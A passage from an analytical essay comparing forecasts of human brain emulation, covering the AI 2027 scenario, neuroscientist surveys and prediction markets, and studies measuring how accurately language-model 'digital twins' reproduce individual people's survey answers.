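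Mass brain scanning therefore comes about two years after superintelligence. The scenario is mainly about something else and covers emulation in a single sentence at the end. It doesn't describe anyone running an emulation, mentions revival only as a possibility, and doesn't explain how the scanning works. At 16,000 microscope-years per brain, scanning eight billion people would take about $10^{14}$ microscope-years, far more than any number of factories could manage in a few years with today's methods. The robots would need a completely different kind of scanner, or would have to preserve the brains quickly and scan them over a much longer period.

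*AI 2027* does argue that physical work could speed up too. It says a fully robotic economy would double in size in about a year, and faster while it could still trade with people. As support, it notes that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that plants and insects can double in weeks. But a car factory builds a finished design, while an emulation project would still have to discover what to scan and how neurons change. Extra robots would help with that only if the project could run many experiments at the same time.

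Clark (2025) reported even earlier dates in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, a mailing-list post. According to Clark, a forecast co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, evidently *AI 2027*, had brain uploading becoming an "emerging technology" in April 2028 and an existing one that October. If the dates do come from the same project, they are hard to reconcile with the race ending of *AI 2027*, which mentions no uploading in its account of 2028 and first mentions brain scanning in 2030.

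According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a concrete scenario gives other people something to disagree with and build on. The dates have since moved both later and earlier. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revision that put superintelligence in 2034, which would move the brain scans to about 2036 if the two-year gap stayed the same. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

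### Where these forecasts part ways

| | Schons | The 2026 memo | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Speeds up some steps | Removes every obstacle except the physical ones | Runs the research and the factories |
| Physical work | Many steps in sequence, at roughly today's pace | The same chemistry, with thousands of machines in parallel | Robots build more robots, and output doubles within a year |
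| Money | Tens of billions of dollars over about two decades | About $10 billion at once | No practical limit |
| What arrives | A running generic emulation | A running emulation of a particular person | Stored scans |
| When | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Six months after AGI at the earliest, more likely over a year | Two years after superintelligence |

Schons and the memo largely agree about the biology. Both say that AI can't shorten the time tissue takes, because it can't speed up the chemistry. Their dates differ because the memo describes a crash programme with unlimited expertise, while Schons describes a small field that has to raise money for each stage and train people to do the work. The memo accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI. It says that spending on the scale of the AI industry could bring them forward, but that nobody is likely to spend that much.

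*AI 2027* differs from both on manufacturing. If robots could build 64,000 microscopes in a few weeks, the memo's longest step would shrink, but growing neurons and testing on mice would still take months. The memo is therefore compatible with a two-year gap between superintelligence and the first human scan. Scanning everyone would require a fundamentally better scanner, and the memo claims that none exists.

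Someone would also have to want an emulation enough to build one. will_aldred (2024) posted the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. By November 2025, the combined forecast of 76 users was 1%. On a related question, users gave the same 1% chance that uploading would come before AGI. They were more optimistic about another technology that might follow AGI, giving a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within the same five years.

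That 1% forecast is hard to reconcile with the memo's estimate of a year or so, even though the memo is estimating how fast a determined project could go, not what will happen. AGI that only matches human workers might leave the neuroscience unsolved for much longer than five years. There might also be little demand, since the memo predicts that an emulation will cost around $40,000 an hour to run and do most work worse than ordinary AI. Even so, 1% seems too low to me. It gives almost no weight to the possibility that a superintelligence arrives soon after AGI and wants human brains scanned for its own reasons, or that a few very rich people would pay billions to be uploaded.

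## What neuroscientists and forecasting communities expect

Most of the dates so far come from people who study emulation or write about it. When researchers surveyed neuroscientists more widely, the median date for a human emulation was about 2125, long after the late 2040s that Schons expects or the 2064 date from Sandberg's model. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus is 2073, and a handful of traders on another site, Manifold, lean towards 2050. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the wording of the questions.

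### The 2024 survey

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. One group, the "engram experts", had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, or on closely related topics. The other group had presented at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

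| | Engram experts | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |

Invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. But about a quarter of respondents dropped out, and the questions about dates came in the fifth of six sections. The date estimates may therefore come from few people beyond the 230 who finished, most of them from COSYNE.

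Respondents read that an emulation would replicate a brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". On a strict reading, this describes a personality-preserving emulation, because it compares the model with one original brain. That is a harder target than the generic emulation Schons has in mind. Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

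| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The stricter definition can't explain the whole gap between the neuroscientists' forecasts and Schons's. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish by 2034, while the median neuroscientist gives a 50% chance that a 300-neuron worm will be emulated by 2045. A worm has little individual character to preserve, so the neuroscientists must also be more pessimistic than Schons about the science.

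### Why 2125 is a coarse number

Respondents had to pick the nearest year from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, and ended with "Never". Rounding shifts the worm and mouse medians by about five years at most. The human median answer was 2125, where the options were further apart, so the underlying median could lie anywhere between 2110 and 2137.

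The 90% year for humans is even vaguer. Every answer from 2175 onwards became 2200, and a respondent whose estimate was 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". The list of dates may also have influenced people without firm views towards this century, since eight of its eleven dates fall in it.

### What the 40% and 62% are probabilities of

Before asking about dates, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether an emulation could in theory reproduce an individual animal's long-term memory behaviour. They described two scenarios.

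In one scenario, researchers have a detailed structural map of the animal's brain, such as they might get after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. They have no recordings of that animal's brain activity, but they have many recordings from other members of the species, covering the electrical properties of every type of brain cell. The median probability was 40%.

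In the other scenario, they have detailed electrical recordings of the same animal's brain cells and a complete map "captured at or below the critical scale", meaning in whatever detail matters for memory. The median for this scenario was 62%.

Unlike the first scenario, the second includes recordings made before the animal dies and guarantees that the map is detailed enough. The extra 22 points may therefore not all come from the recordings. A respondent who worried that preservation loses important molecules would have raised their estimate because of the guarantee alone.

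Respondents were judging only whether an animal's brain could in theory be emulated if all the data were already in hand, so neither number is a forecast. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* nevertheless reported the 40% as the average probability that "we might one day be able to emulate a human brain".

The two sets of answers are also hard to reconcile. If the medians count "Never" as later than any date, at least half the respondents were 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by about 2200. An emulation can exist only if it is possible, so the median for theoretical feasibility should also have been about 90%, unless respondents expected future researchers to have better data than either scenario offered. The median was 62%. Many respondents probably answered the date question as if it began "if this ever happens".

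On that reading, 2125 is the median for cases where emulation succeeds, like the 2064 in Sandberg's model, and the overall chance of emulation reaches 50% later. If emulation had a 62% chance of succeeding, the overall chance would reach 50% in the year by which 81% of the successful cases had occurred. Interpolating between the 50% and 90% years puts that at roughly 2180. Medians of separate questions don't combine exactly, so this estimate shows only that the choice of reading shifts the date by decades.

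Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median. The median for emulation differs by only one point, although emulation needs far more information than decoding a few memories. That makes sense if most of the doubt on both questions is about whether structure is enough without recordings of activity. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, only 45.6% agreed that anyone could read even one memory from a static snapshot of a brain.

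### Who ran the survey

All three of the survey's authors have a stake in brain preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University, wrote *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after legal death, and is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation. McKenzie is affiliated with Apex Neuroscience, a research non-profit, and discloses in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that he works for Oregon Brain Preservation, which offers brain preservation. CryoDAO, a Swiss research association with Kendziorra on its board, paid for the study.

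This matters more for the feasibility estimates than for the dates, because a preserved customer can wait until 2125, but the business depends on preserved structure being enough. The researchers also wrote the background information that respondents read, and told them to assume that preservation had gone perfectly. But they published the questions and all the answers, and an enthusiast would hardly have invented a median as late as 2125 for human emulation.

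McKenzie's probability that ideal preservation keeps enough information is higher than the median. He thinks recordings of each brain are very unlikely to be needed, because long-term memories survive cardiac arrest. Even so, he suggests that others use the 41% in their own estimates instead of his number.

### A larger survey with a lower number

Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, surveyed a much broader group. In April and May 2025 they emailed 280,225 people who had published in neuroscience journals and analysed 2,657 replies. The response rate was 1.39%. Most respondents had trained in health or natural sciences, and their main fields were clinical and cognitive neuroscience.

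In the survey, 21.85% of respondents agreed, partially or totally, that "Advances in neuroscience will achieve 'mental uploading'", defined as transferring a human's mental activity to a synthetic device. Navarro-Peña and colleagues compare this with the 62% from the earlier survey and conclude that their respondents are more conservative about uploading, but the two numbers measure different things.

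| | The 62% | The 21.85% |
|---|---|---|
| What the number is | The median respondent's probability | The share of respondents who agreed |
| The claim | An emulation could in theory be created | Neuroscience will achieve uploading |
| Whose brain | An animal's | A human's |
| Data granted in advance | A complete map and detailed recordings | None |
| What has to carry over | Long-term memory behaviour | Mental activity |

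Suppose 100 neuroscientists each think there is a 62% chance that emulation is possible with perfect data and, if it is possible, a 50% chance that anyone will ever collect such data and use it. Each then gives uploading a 31% chance of being achieved. None would agree that neuroscience *will* achieve it, so the same 100 people would produce 62% in a survey on whether emulation is possible and 0% in a survey on whether it will be achieved.

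The word "transferred" may also have put people off, since someone can expect an emulation to work and still deny that anyone's mental activity has moved into it. Only 34.69% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on different physical substrates, an idea uploading more or less requires.

The date question gives a fairer comparison. At least half of the earlier respondents seem to have been 90% confident of a human emulation by about 2200, which is close to saying that someone will achieve it. That share is still far above 22%, though the gap would shrink if the earlier respondents were assuming success without saying so. The samples also differ. Nearly nine in ten of the earlier respondents came from COSYNE, and in the later survey computational neuroscientists were among those most in favour of treating the brain as a computer, while clinical and molecular neuroscientists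 were less in favour.

The later question's placement probably lowered agreement further. In the published list, the uploading item comes between one on mind reading and one claiming that reality is a simulation produced by our brains. Navarro-Peña and colleagues call immortality through uploading "even more far-fetched" than mind reading, so neither team was neutral.

### What Metaculus users forecast

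Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016; short title *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*) had a combined forecast of 1% from 434 users in October 2025. It resolves Yes if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human", based on direct simulation of the connectome and whatever physical detail that requires, before any other digital system matches or surpasses "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". The criteria don't include having a particular person's memories, so a generic emulation would be enough.

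If neither technology has appeared by 1 January 2060, the question resolves as Ambiguous. Until an edit in October 2018, it would have resolved as No, so forecasters who doubted that either would arrive in time had a reason to enter a lower probability. Forecasts are now conditional on at least one of them arriving by that date.

The question is therefore about whether human-level AI or human emulation comes first, and the 1% gives almost no information about dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and a human emulation in 2045 should answer much the same as someone who thinks emulation is impossible. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* shows how much it matters that AI might come first. Its forecast, which assumes no AGI, was 38%, though only about seven people had traded on it.

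The main source for dates is the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). The median of its 173 forecasters was November 2073 in October 2025 and was unchanged in November. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from January 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters collectively give a 25% chance to a human emulation before 2042 and another 25% to one after 2207, or never.

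The 25% chance of emulation before 2042 is hard to reconcile with the 1% forecast for uploading within five years of AGI, on the question that will_aldred posted. If both forecasts were right, nearly all of the 25% would have to come from cases where AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and emulation follows more than five years later but before 2042. A single careful forecaster would be unlikely to believe this, but different groups answered the two questions, and some of the 2019 question's forecasts may be years old. Users may also think "uploading" requires more than emulating a brain "in full", such as the survival of a particular person.

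Forecasts are less stable on questions that fewer people answer. In Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), forecasters estimate the largest number of people that will be uploaded in any five-year period. When 51 people had answered, the median was 177,500. When 52 had answered, it was 74,900 on one copy of the page and 93,700 on another, and the middle half of the forecast ran from a few hundred people to about 16 million.

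### Manifold and the tests for an upload

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and the price of a Yes share serves as the probability. In Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?*, about ten traders had put the chance at 10%. To resolve Yes, a team must

- scan a human brain, capturing at least 90% of its synapses, neurons and glial cells, with their connections and relevant molecular details,
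- use the data to recreate the structures responsible for the person's memory, cognition and personality,
- show that the upload can describe at least ten specific memories, which people who know the person confirm, and that its behaviour convinces a panel of at least three experts, and
- bring the upload within 5% of the person's earlier performance on cognitive and behavioural tests.

The team must also publish a report and provide video or photographic evidence, and two independent groups must validate the result. The question's author then decides at their discretion.

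Only the scan requirement clearly separates an emulation from a behavioural copy. The criteria allow the ten memories to appear in the person's diaries and messages, so a language model trained on those records might well describe them correctly, and it might convince the panel too. A team could scan a brain, build a poor model from the scan and use a language model to generate most of the responses. Whether that counted would depend on how strictly the author enforced the second condition, the only one without a test. The 5% rule could also exclude a genuine emulation, since a healthy person who retook the tests a month later might miss that margin.

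Other Manifold questions gave much higher odds in February 2026. In *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer?*, about six traders put 34% on an upload before 2040 and another 18% on one in the following decade. *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer before 2075?* stood at 74%, with about 15 traders. A yes requires a published claim, endorsed by at least ten signatories, that a person's memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self now operate in a computer. Nobody has a test for transferred consciousness, so that part would depend on whether ten people were willing to sign.

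For roughly the same date, the median neuroscientist gives 10%, Metaculus 50% and Manifold 74%. The Manifold figure deserves the least weight because one confident trader can move such a small market.

### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Metaculus will accept forecasts of the first full human emulation until the end of 2100 and plans to resolve the question in 2300. Hardly any of the forecasters will ever see their score, so they can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do every day.

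An earlier deadline helps less than it seems to. Take the two Manifold forecasts for 2040, 10% and 34%, and suppose that they concerned exactly the same event. If 2040 comes without an upload, both forecasters will have expected that outcome, one with 90% confidence and the other with 66%. The result favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only

$$\frac{0.90}{0.66} \approx 1.4.$$

Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about ten independent results like this in a row. Forecasts of human emulation can't provide them, because every question depends on the same event.

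The animal forecasts offer a better test. The median neuroscientist is 90% confident of a worm emulation by 2055, so a failure to produce one by then would count heavily against that forecast. Someone would still have to decide whether a given worm model behaves indistinguishably from its original, and a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the same difficulty in grading a survey that asked AI experts by what year each of 32 milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It calls deciding when AI first achieved something "hard and subjective", even though many of those milestones were much more concrete than emulating an animal.

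### Why agreement would not make them accurate

Averaging many guesses cancels errors only if people make different errors. If each person's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$, then the error of the average of $n$ people has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

Suppose each neuroscientist's forecast is typically wrong by 40 years. If their errors were independent, the average of 230 forecasts would be wrong by less than three years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be wrong by about 28 years, and surveying a million people would hardly reduce that. Their errors are probably correlated, because neuroscientists read the same journals, know of the same failed attempts to model the worm, and have never seen an emulation succeed. Nobody can measure how strong the correlation is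 until the true date is known.

People are also poor judges of how much their colleagues agree with them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to guess what others would say about decoding memories from a preserved brain. The guesses correlated at 0.76 with the respondents' own answers, the strongest relationship in the survey, even though those answers split into two camps. Navarro-Peña and colleagues found a milder mismatch. About 74% of their respondents thought it common for neuroscientists to believe that all mental activity reduces to brain function, but only 64% believed it themselves.

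Respondents' estimates for decoding memories did not correlate significantly with their self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or neural modelling. The engram experts gave a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance. In the comments, some people who had agreed that memories are stored mainly in synaptic connections added that it could "go either way", or called their answer "wild speculation".

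## Building behavioural copies of people and measuring their accuracy

Researchers already build behavioural copies of people by the thousand, but how closely the copies match those people is still an open question. On a large US survey, the best copies give the same answer as the person they imitate to 75% of the questions. The people they imitate repeat only about 80% of their own answers two weeks later, but always picking the most popular answer scores 59%. When the questions have little to do with the records used to build a copy, hundreds of facts about a person can add almost nothing to its accuracy.

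### How researchers build and score a copy

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Collect records of a person, such as a long interview, answers to hundreds of survey questions, or years of messages.
2. Set aside some of the person's answers, which the model will never see.
3. Give the remaining records to a language model.
4. Ask the model the held-back questions and tell it to answer as that person would.
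5. Compare its answers with the person's own, and repeat for hundreds of people.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to put the records into the prompt. If they don't fit, a retrieval program can pick out the passages most relevant to each question. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on the records, which changes its parameters.

A copy's accuracy score depends on the marking rule. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the copy scores 0 under exact matching but $1 - 1/6$, or 0.833, under a rule that rewards closeness. Closeness scores run high because even random answers earn partial credit, so percentages from different studies often can't be compared.

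People also disagree with themselves. Someone may call their health "good" in June and "excellent" in July although nothing has changed. Researchers therefore put the same questions to the same people again, often about two weeks later, and use the result as a yardstick:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{copy's accuracy}}{\text{person's test-retest consistency}}$$

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, gives a worked example. It holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, its standard copies reach 71.7% accuracy on held-back questions. The participants' own consistency averaged 81.72% across the 17 test tasks, as Deng, Ye and Candogan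 (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, report. So

$$\frac{0.717}{0.8172} \approx 0.877.$$

The copies predicted people's answers 87.7% as well as the people's own repeat answers did. Many questions have an answer that most people give, so a method that uses no information about a person also scores well above zero. The 87.7% is therefore not a measure of how much of a person the copies captured.

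A copy's accuracy can exceed the person's own consistency. If someone is undecided about a question and answers at random, saying yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, two of their answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A copy that always says yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.8 / 0.68$, or about 118%.

### Copies built from two-hour interviews

The best-known agents come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script about their life story and views on society and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played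 five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The revised version puts each person's records into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5. The team screened all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had already asked in other words, since a copy could answer those by repeating the interview. They scored the copies' answers to the remaining 150 questions by exact match.

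| What the prediction used | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| The sample's most popular answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
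| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the share of the gap that each method closes between guessing the most popular answer (59.3%) and the person's own consistency (79.5%). This is a stricter test than normalised accuracy. Demographics, which many simulated surveys rely on, barely beat guessing the most popular answer. An interview closes half the gap, and an interview and a survey together close two-thirds of it.

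Accounts of this study often use an older figure for the normalised accuracy of the interview copies. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), for example, gives 85%, which is close to the 87% in the revision. Three of Park's team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

The copies also predicted personality fairly well. Trait scores from copies built from interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own scores, compared with 0.73 for copies built from demographics alone and 0.95 when participants retook the test. The copies built from interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.47 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the sample average for everyone gives an average error of 0.65, and participants' retest scores differed from their earlier ones by an average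 of 0.30.

The copies did much worse at predicting choices in economic games. In one game, a player decides how much money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies with both kinds of record missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for copies with only demographics and 0.28 for guessing the sample average for everyone. People came within 0.21 of their own earlier choices. The two-hour interviews therefore gave the model no measurable help in predicting what someone would do with real money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may record the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when incentives change.

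### The same kind of copy on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They then asked the same questions of copies with each person's full record, copies with only 14 demographic facts, and a model with no information about the person. They scored answers by how close they were to the person's own.

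| What the model had | Accuracy | Gain over random answers | Share of the full-record gain | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.119 | 100% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.117 | 98% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.105 | 88% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0 | 0% | 0.001 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the copies with full records were off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for random answers. Nearly all of that improvement came from general patterns the model had learned about how people answer. Giving the copies more than 500 of a person's answers instead of 14 facts improved the result by 0.002, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

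Full records had a clearer benefit for the correlations, raising the average from 0.145 to 0.197. These correlations measure whether people who score high on a given question also have copies that score high on it. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

A full record improves the correlation but does not change accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies with only demographics might give 3 for both, while copies with full records might give 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

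The correlations in the table compare different people on one question. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team instead compared one person's answers across many questions, which gives much higher numbers. Most people score higher on openness than on neuroticism, for instance, so a copy of an average person would match almost anyone's profile fairly well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) asks researchers to state the level at which they tested a copy, because it can pass at one level and fail at another.

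### Five distortions, and how far interviews correct them

Peng's team used the same data to identify five systematic differences between copies and people. Park's team then checked for versions of all five in their own copies built from interviews and surveys.

| Distortion | In the 19 new studies | In the copies with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to the bare model's answers than to the person's | Agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the bare model 64% |
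| Stereotyping | Answers were about twice as close to those of a demographics-only copy as to the person's | Agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points |
| Uneven accuracy | Better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | Gaps of under 3 points by education and income |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of other people and of technology, including hiring algorithms | Almost no lean towards either US party, a narrower test |
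| Excessive rationality | Near-perfect factual knowledge, and few of the usual quirks in choosing between options | No improvement in the economic games |

In the rationality tests, the copies showed people's tendency to stick with a preselected option strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the famous result from their training text. A copy that reproduces well-known findings in a test may therefore be repeating the psychology literature.

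The two studies differ in several ways, and their results conflict on most of these measures. Park's gain of 12 points over demographics is in exact matches, while Peng's gain of 0.2 points is in closeness, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the contrast. Park's newer model is probably not the main reason for the conflict, because Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any of their set-ups was 0.232.

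A better explanation is that accuracy depends on how closely the questions relate to the records. Someone's church attendance and views on abortion are good predictors of their other answers on religion and family, but weaker predictors of whether they would trust a hiring algorithm. Park's economic games fit this explanation. They used the same people, records and model as the survey test, but the questions were of a different kind, and the rich data no longer gave an advantage.

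### Household panels

Two studies from 2026 used surveys that were not designed for making copies. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) took 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households since 1984. They gave three small open models up to 766 of each person's answers from 2023 and tested the models on 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for close answers on ordered scales. The best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the figure from Peng's team. Giving one of the models full records rather than no personal data raised its accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in Peng's study.

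The researchers drew the test questions at random from the same questionnaires as the records. Although they removed near-duplicates, a model with data showing that someone rents a small flat and works part time can probably predict a good deal about their housing costs and income. That would suit a company that wants to fill gaps in its customer data, but it is easier than predicting what the person would do in a new situation.

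*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built copies of people in a Dutch survey panel from answers they gave before 2023, then tested the copies on later answers. One task was to predict answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires from earlier one-off surveys. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers exactly. Background facts raised that to 50.7%, and past survey answers to 53.1%. The best result from any model was 53.6%. For all three models in the study, years of survey answers raised accuracy only two to two and a half points above the level reached with background facts.

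The Dutch copies imitated the population as a whole better than they imitated individual people. Adding personal records brought the overall spread of answers to each question much closer to the real one. But when the researchers grouped people by their patterns of answers and then grouped the copies the same way, the two groupings hardly agreed. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 11 of 12 set-ups scored about 0.01 or less, and the best scored 0.133. The copies did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on people with rare patterns of answers, who are the most important to tell apart.

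### Whether copies can stand in for human subjects

Suppose a researcher plans an experiment with 1,000 people and recruits only 900. Wang and colleagues asked whether copies could make up the difference without making the results less precise. The standard statistical method for combining the two corrects the copies' average error using the human answers, so biased copies do no harm. But the copies help only if they predict which people will answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version of the experiment. If $\rho$ is that correlation, $n$ the number of people recruited and $N$ the number planned, the shortfall can be made up only when

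$$\rho^2 > 1 - \frac{n}{N}.$$

If a study has 900 people instead of 1,000, copies can make up for the missing tenth only if $\rho$ exceeds about 0.316. In 12 experiments with Twin-2K-500 copies, the median $\rho$ was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. At 0.028, even an unlimited number of copies would add less information than one extra person per thousand. The team repeated the exercise 500 times for each experiment, and the copies never made up for the missing tenth.

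In the framing experiment, which tested how the wording of a choice shifts people's preferences, the copies' average effect was reasonably close to the human one, at 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76. But their $\rho$ was 0.003, so they were useless for predicting whom the wording would affect more.

Wang and colleagues then tested six models on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. This topic should have suited the copies better because party membership bears directly on the answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222. The most that any model could have improved precision was equivalent to adding about 7% more human subjects. Newer models came closer to the human averages, but they weren't always better at telling individuals apart.

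### Personality from social media posts

Writing may be the only record someone leaves behind, so it matters whether a model can imitate a person from writing alone. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models answer a 60-question personality inventory as each person. They compared the results with the people's real trait scores and with the models' answers without any posts.

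Reading people's posts helped in some cases and not in others. GPT-4's estimates of people's openness were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale when it had read their posts, and 0.58 when it had not. Two much smaller models were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts, because they guessed that people were quite open and most of the sample was. GPT-4's errors were also very uneven, at about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

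All four models are old, and 870 words is not much text, so a current model with more text might do better. Splitting the results into typical and unusual people is still worth copying, because it shows when a low average error comes from describing a typical person.

### What makes a copy better

The German study gives the clearest evidence that more data helps. Going from basic demographics to the full set of answers raised the models' accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and the correlation between people by 0.22. Most of the improvement came in the middle of that range, and the last quarter of the answers added very little to the correlation. The order of the questions hardly mattered, and those that divide people most evenly were no more useful than a random selection of the same size.

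Adding more interview material also brings diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. The team estimated that participants stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to another four in ten could be inferred from what they said.

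Training on behaviour also helps. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, the fine-tuned model in the table above, from 69.0% to 75.2%. The training data paired other participants' records with their answers to the same survey questions. When the model was trained on demographics alone, its accuracy was only 62.2%, so the gain depended on the rich records as well as the training. Training also brought the variation in the copies' answers closer to that among real people.

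This kind of training requires other people's answers to the same questions, which nobody has for a new question. Where those answers exist, a language model may not be necessary. A standard statistical method based on decision trees scored 72.6%, about the same as Claude with interviews and surveys. In the economic games, fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

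Deng and colleagues improved a model's predictions of whether a person would buy a product at a given price by giving it less data. They used an automated procedure to work out which of the person's survey answers mattered and how. It selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a liking for distinctive brands. For new people and products, accuracy rose from 57.3% with the full survey record to 62.3% with the selected answers. Participants repeated their own decisions 85% of the time, so the copies were still much less accurate than that. The result suggests that models often fail to use relevant facts that are already in the prompt.

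### Conversations with people who know the original

According to *Identity from the Outside*, questionnaire scores leave out live interaction, judges who know the person intimately, and any test over time. Researchers have begun to work on the first two.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had people hold blind conversations with copies of someone they knew. Fine-tuned copies with a memory of past messages passed as the person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best copies that relied on prompting alone.

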